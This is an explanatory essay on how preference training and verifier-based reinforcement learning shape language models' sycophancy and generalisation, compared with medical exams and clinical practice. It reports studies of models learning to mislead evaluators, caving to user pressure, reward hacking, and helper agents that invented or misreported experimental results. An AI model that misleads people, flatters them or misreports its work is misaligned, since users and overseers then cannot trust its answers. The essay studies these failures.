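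In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the earlier paper's evidence. They examined the code and found that the question-answering reward models never saw the story the questions were about, and the model in training saw only the beginning of it. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In their own runs with this code, the model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

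They then repeated the experiment that used a general reward model, but gave both the reward model and the model in training the full story. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

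Their result fits the covariance account well. A reward model that has not seen the story cannot score right answers higher than equally plausible wrong ones, so the reward covaries with how right an answer sounds but not with whether it is right. When the reward model can see the story, the reward also covaries with being right. The original experiment resembles a doctor who has barely looked at an X-ray explaining it to a patient who has not seen it at all, which can happen but is a poor model of how developers train assistants. The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators also lack full information, but they did not mention this in their own paper.

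The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one experiment and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether their more accurate model's remaining errors were also more convincing. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they write that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. But their work undermines the evidence that standard RLHF with hired raters produces an effect as large as the 2024 experiment suggested.

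### Clients first, school later

In the best-documented public recipes, preference training comes before RLVR. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 went through SFT, then preference training with DPO, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same order for its reasoning model and its ordinary assistant, but also describes a separate line of models that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The models trained in the usual order learned to satisfy preferences before their main practice on tasks with checkable answers, a bit like students who work with patients before taking their exams.

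In the idealised formula, the order makes no difference. Each stage multiplies an answer's probability by its own weight, and multiplication gives the same result in either order:

final probability ∝ base probability × exp(approval/β₁) × exp(correctness/β₂)

In the model that starts with 30% independent work, suppose raters approve 80% of the answers that follow the suggestion but only 50% of the independent ones, the reverse of the success rates. Five rounds of selection by approval reduce the independent share from 30% to 4%, and five rounds with the verifier then bring it back to 30%. If the verifier comes first, the share rises to 82%, and approval then reduces it to 30%. So a verifier used after approval can in principle undo its effects, if the verifier's questions contain the same sort of suggestions.

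Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so it can matter a lot whether preference training comes before or after training with a verifier. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group follow the same suggestion, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This happens in 6% of groups when 30% of attempts are independent of the suggestion, and in about 73% when only 4% are. Preference training that comes first can therefore leave the verifier with few independent answers to reward. This may be a practical concern, since Yao and colleagues found that when a user names another answer, most post-trained models abandon high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

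The penalty for drift adds to the problem because it keeps the model close to its starting point, which for RLVR in Tülu 3 already included any habits learned from preference training. Putting checked practice last also has an advantage, because no later preference training can undo what the model learned from it. DeepSeek's R1 came closer to the professional order, but it differs from Tülu 3 and the OLMo models in many other ways. A fair test would train copies of one base model on the same data in both orders.

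### Answer keys and users who are wrong

Developers can also put the user's pressure into the training tasks. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, included GRPO with a reward for the outcome as one of the methods they compared. In one set of tasks, a user challenges a right answer by asking whether the model is sure. In another, the user's question already includes a false claim. The results for the first set, with all figures in percent, were:

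| Model | Accuracy without pressure | Under pressure, untrained | Under pressure, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 55.6 | 12.4 | 36.6 |
| Mistral | 51.9 | 18.3 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.8 | 13.2 | 45.2 |

GRPO recovered between 37% and 72% of the accuracy that the models had lost under pressure. So, as expected from the worked example, reinforcement learning on correctness can select against pleasing the user when the tasks include cases where the pleasing answer is wrong.

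The resistance was fairly narrow, though, and seems to have depended partly on the challenge's exact wording. When the researchers changed the user's challenge to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", the trained Llama 2 model was right only 16.7% of the time. When the question contained a false claim, training on challenges raised accuracy from 6.8% to 14.2%, while training on such claims directly raised it to 28.0%.

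It also became reluctant to accept help. In 1,000 cases where a model had been wrong, the user tentatively suggested the right answer. After GRPO, the three models accepted it between 36% and 50% of the time, whereas models that were only told to think step by step accepted it between 61% and 75% of the time. The choice of tasks can explain this. Imagine three habits, and suppose that rechecking gives the right answer 80% of the time:

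| Training tasks | Always keep the first answer | Always accept the user's answer | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user objects only to right answers | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| The user objects equally often to right and wrong answers, and corrects the wrong ones | 50% | 50% | 80% |

If the user is always wrong, the verifier rewards stubbornness more than thought. Rechecking earns the most reward only when the tasks also include users who are right. In some versions, therefore, the parent should correctly say that the sister gets 11.25 after the model has answered 2.25.

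Beigi and colleagues' own method avoided much of the problem without such a mixture. It also rewarded each reasoning step for making the correct answer more certain. Its models accepted 65% to 80% of valid corrections and resisted false ones better. But accepting a hesitant suggestion that comes with no reason is only weak evidence of good judgement, since a model that accepts everything would score 100% on valid corrections.

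In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a better test, in which the model sees a reference note with relevant evidence. They trained four models to hold on to right answers, using DPO rather than a verifier. On a set of fact-checking questions, this training made one Llama model give in to unsupported pressure 33 percentage points less often. But it also made the model 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing the evidence, depending on whether the note came from the user.

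Training on both kinds of example helped, as the table would suggest, but resistance to pressure and response to evidence improved together in only 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Many of the same parts of the network were involved in both, which may be why changing one often changed the other. Ma and colleagues did not test whether RLVR with a balanced set of tasks would separate the two better.

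Opinions have no answer key to train against, so *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question and evidence before any pressure was applied. Another language model judged whether the two answers agreed, and GRPO rewarded consistency. To discourage stubbornness, each question came with two opposing sets of evidence, and the model had to change its position when the evidence changed.

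On factual questions, this reduced the drift under pressure by about a third in four models, though by only 9% in Qwen3. It also reduced drift under some kinds of pressure that the training had not included, by up to 17 points on one test. But the reward favours consistent answers whether or not they are correct. If the model answers the syrup question with 2.25 millilitres when there is no pressure, the reward encourages it to keep that answer when a pharmacist objects without giving a reason.

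Before this training, models specialised in reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, had drifted least under pressure on factual questions. But on opinion questions they scored worst for hedging and for siding with the user's view. R1 scored 0.21, compared with 0.10 for Mistral and 0.07 for Llama 3.1. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what RLVR did, but the pattern is what we would expect if training on questions with checkable answers teaches independence mainly on questions of that kind.

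## Does skill trained against an answer key carry over into practice?

Medical exams, like maths problems with an answer key, may be poor preparation for other kinds of question, since a doctor seeing a patient has no list of options that includes the right answer. In medicine, though, researchers can study how a doctor's patients fared after the exam.

### Exam scores and patients' survival

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who look after patients in US hospitals. It uses data from 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Each doctor had a score on the internal medicine certification exam and a set of "milestone" ratings, which supervisors give during residency for knowledge,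 patient care, professionalism and other skills. The researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and between patients, and for the doctors' years of experience.

Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days. Since 3.5% of all patients died in the first week, the difference in deaths is about three per 1,000 stays. After 30 days, the relative gap in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%, and readmissions no longer differed.

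The supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7% more likely to die in the first week than those of low-rated doctors, but the confidence interval runs from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely, so this could easily be chance. According to the American Board of Internal Medicine's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), even the rating for medical knowledge, which is meant to measure the same thing as the exam, did not predict patients' outcomes. The board sets the exam and employs the study's lead author, so it has an interest in this result.

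A link between exam scores and patient survival does not prove that studying for the exam saved anyone, because doctors who do well in exams may be more careful people. ABIM (2025) reports a similar link for more than 4,000 hospitalists who took its continuing assessment after they had qualified. The researchers compared the scores with the outcomes of patients seen in the two years before the assessment, so taking it can't have improved those outcomes. The exam measures something that matters to patients, whether or not doctors gained it by studying for the exam.

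Supervisors' ratings seem to predict whether patients will like a doctor. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, linked the ratings of 1,349 new doctors, mostly in family medicine, to 87,885 patient surveys. Doctors with high ratings for professionalism or communication got the most favourable answer 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often, depending on the question. The sample is under 3% of the trainees rated in the years studied, because most went on to work at sites that did not use the survey company.

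Supervisors can also recognise good work, at least when they know what to look for and are willing to give low marks. Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, compared the training ratings of 327 vascular surgeons with the results of 4,213 operations to repair an aneurysm of the aorta. They used the ratings that experts had picked out in advance as most relevant to this operation. Among graduates of training programmes with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, one extra point on a surgeon's rating was associated with half the odds of a major complication. Most programmes had higher averages, and in those the researchers found no statistically significant effect. They suggest that programmes with low averages may use more of the scale.

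Exams and supervisors also seem to measure different things. *Pediatric residency milestone performance* reports that at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, licensing exam scores did not predict the ratings trainees later received. Trainees usually know when a supervisor is watching and may take more care then than at other times.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that experience produces trustworthy intuition only when the environment is regular enough to learn and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Exam questions meet both conditions, but a hospital ward meets them unevenly, because a patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went home.

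In a doctor's education, the evidence for exams is stronger than the evidence for supervision, at least for hospitalists. But the exam probably works as a measure partly because most candidates have also spent years examining patients. A hospital could trust the score much less if someone had passed by memorising every past question.

### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks that language models resemble that candidate. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the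 second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then on generated variations.

He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. His example was a model that fixes a bug by introducing another one and, when the user points this out, brings back the original bug. Developers pretrain on all the text they can get, so they hardly need to choose what to include. For reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build, and he suspects that they base these, perhaps unintentionally, on the public tests on which they want a new model to do well. Patel joked that the human researchers are then the ones hacking the reward. If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, their test scores will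 rise faster than their usefulness.

Patel asked what the more talented student had been doing before those 100 hours, and suggested that pretraining might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever answered that he did not think pretraining had a human counterpart. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

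He has long experience, but he offered an analogy and gave no measurements. His company is also betting on a better way to make models generalise, which he declined to describe. He may be right about how developers choose their tasks, but only the developers could confirm it. His claim that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" is easier to test, because researchers can train a model on maths alone and then try it on other tasks.

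### From maths to other work

An early result was encouraging. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reported that models trained on maths with reinforcement learning generalised well to other areas, while models trained on maths with SFT often lost general abilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 maths problems from that earlier project and got a more mixed picture. The scores are percentages:

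| Test | Qwen3 14B, before | Qwen3 14B, after | Gemma 3 12B, before | Gemma 3 12B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
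| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models improved at maths. On both planning and tool use, one model improved and the other got worse, although they had trained on the same problems. Qwen started as a base model and Gemma as a finished assistant, which may explain some of the difference. Neither model's scores on the healthcare exams changed much. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its CodeContests score reached 30.2%, but its tool use and instruction following got slightly worse.

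Some of the larger changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. The base model surely understood the passages better than its score implies, and had perhaps been answering in a format the marking program didn't accept. The SFT versions of both models scored 0% on two tests, which looks more like unfinished or badly formatted answers than a complete loss of knowledge. This is a reason to be careful with claims that SFT makes models forget.

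Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In their idealised version, training keeps the strategies that the practice problems support most, in the same proportions to one another, and drops the rest. Suppose that on some new task a base model calculates 50% of the time, estimates 30% and asks for missing information 20%. Maths problems normally contain all the information needed, so suppose that training on them supports only calculating and estimating. Calculating then rises to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and asking falls to zero. The model gets better at tasks that need calculation and worse at tasks where it should ask for information. A real model would not drop a strategy completely, but the example shows how good practice on one kind of task can make a model worse at another.

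Maths generally seems to be the best subject to practise. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses statistical bounds rather than plain scores, found that maths training helped in every other area examined, while training on database queries made maths worse. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) found that practice on code alone carried over much less than practice on maths alone. However, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training more than doubled scores on puzzles but impaired coding. School maths, at least, doesn't seem to displace other knowledge. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model's average score on science and coding tests rose from 53.5% to 55.1% after ordinary training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

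None of this shows that the answer key was responsible for the gains. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested that by varying the questions and the reward separately. They trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts at a time, using either a verifier or a preference-trained reward model that never saw a reference answer. All figures are percentages:

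| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on chat prompts, with predicted approval as the reward, improved maths and programming almost as much as training on maths with an answer key. The answer key was clearly better only on the hardest maths. This is evidence that checkable skill doesn't have to come from checkable rewards. However, most of the gain in maths and code appeared with only 1,000 prompts, so much of it may come from drawing out skills the model already had, for which a rough signal can be enough. Yin and colleagues also point out that a good reward model may detect correct reasoning. Their runs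 were short, and DeepSeek didn't use reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because of reward hacking in long runs.

The conversation scores also need some caution, because another language model judged which of two answers was better. Arena-Hard therefore measures a kind of approval, and a model trained on predicted preferences ought to do well on it. After correcting for length and formatting, a 14-point gap remained between chat training with the reward model and maths training with the verifier. The test doesn't measure whether the people asking would have ended up better off.

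### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents a task much closer to professional work. The researchers took a research question from each of two unpublished papers and had an agent write its own paper about it. They then asked people who had written the original papers to grade the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments.

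The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although the researchers had to patch a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who also thought the opening ideas resembled their own. But they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

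One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agent considered six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. AI reviewers had repeatedly rejected drafts, often for the same reasons human reviewers later gave. The two agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and neither started over with a new approach. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

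Sutskever's account would predict roughly this pattern. A program can check whether code runs, so developers can train for that, but no program can reliably check whether six failed attempts justify a general conclusion. But the study doesn't show that training caused the difference. Research judgement is hard for people too, and no human researcher tried the same questions in six days; the original authors had spent months on them. They also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. When they repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared, but newer models might do better.

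Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs, so trying to please doesn't explain the agents' failures. The agents began with more appealing claims and dropped them when the experiments didn't support them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. Greenblatt, by contrast, saw agents oversell their work. Two papers are too few to establish which is more typical, but they show that a model can report its results honestly and still do poor research.

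### Exam knowledge and worried people

In medicine the gap between test and practice can be larger. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

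Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing actions and worse at naming conditions.

Part of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. An exam question already includes the relevant symptoms, but a doctor has to draw them out of the patient. More was lost afterwards, as the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations but many users didn't include it in their answer. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right, and users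 could hardly tell which. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Models' scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well their users did on the same conditions. In several cases, a model got over 80% on the questions while its users got under 20%. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* argues that scoring questions one at a time can also overstate how well a model would handle a whole case. If a case needs five decisions in a row and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole case right only 59% of the time.

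The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone who really has the headache might describe it better. The models date from before RLVR became standard in training, so the study can't show what RLVR does. It does show that a model can have exam knowledge and still fail to give useful advice, for reasons other than flattery.

### After qualification

Doctors also learn to take a history by practising on the wards. Models have read far more medicine than any student, but reading doesn't give them practice with patients, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that developers can't count on maths exercises to make up for that. Developers could train models on simulated patients instead, but when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. A model trained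 this way might learn to help patients who explain themselves unusually well.

A doctor also keeps learning from cases after she qualifies. In Smith and colleagues' data, the odds of a major complication were about 1% lower for each additional operation a surgeon had done, although better surgeons may also get more patients. A released model normally doesn't change until the developer trains it again. Sutskever would like to change this, and imagines releasing something like an eager 15-year-old who learns a job by doing it. What such a model learned would depend heavily on the kind of feedback it got. A parent who asks about a sick child can approve of an answer in a second, but the developer will seldom hear whether the child got better.

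Accountability also differs. A doctor who harms a patient can lose her licence, and she knows this when she writes a prescription. Lawsuits and lost customers give a model's developer a reason to improve it, but the model itself has no licence to lose and is affected only by the changes the developer makes. The hospitalists Gray and colleagues studied all practised under professional supervision, so the study shows that better exam scores go with better care among doctors who are already accountable. It leaves open how much exam knowledge would achieve without that accountability.

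Patients' approval changes a doctor more slowly and less directly than approval can change a model. After years of disappointed patients, she may start prescribing antibiotics too readily, but she won't forget how to calculate a dose. Preference training changes the same parameters a model uses for arithmetic, though this doesn't necessarily make its arithmetic worse. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on predicted approval improved it.

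In one respect, a model is better protected than a doctor. A parent who insists on 2.25 millilitres may talk the model out of the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but the model's parameters don't change and the next parent starts with the same model, whereas a doctor remembers the argument. However, if the developer collects that parent's approval and trains on it, the change will affect everyone who uses the new version, while a doctor who gives in too easily affects only her own patients.
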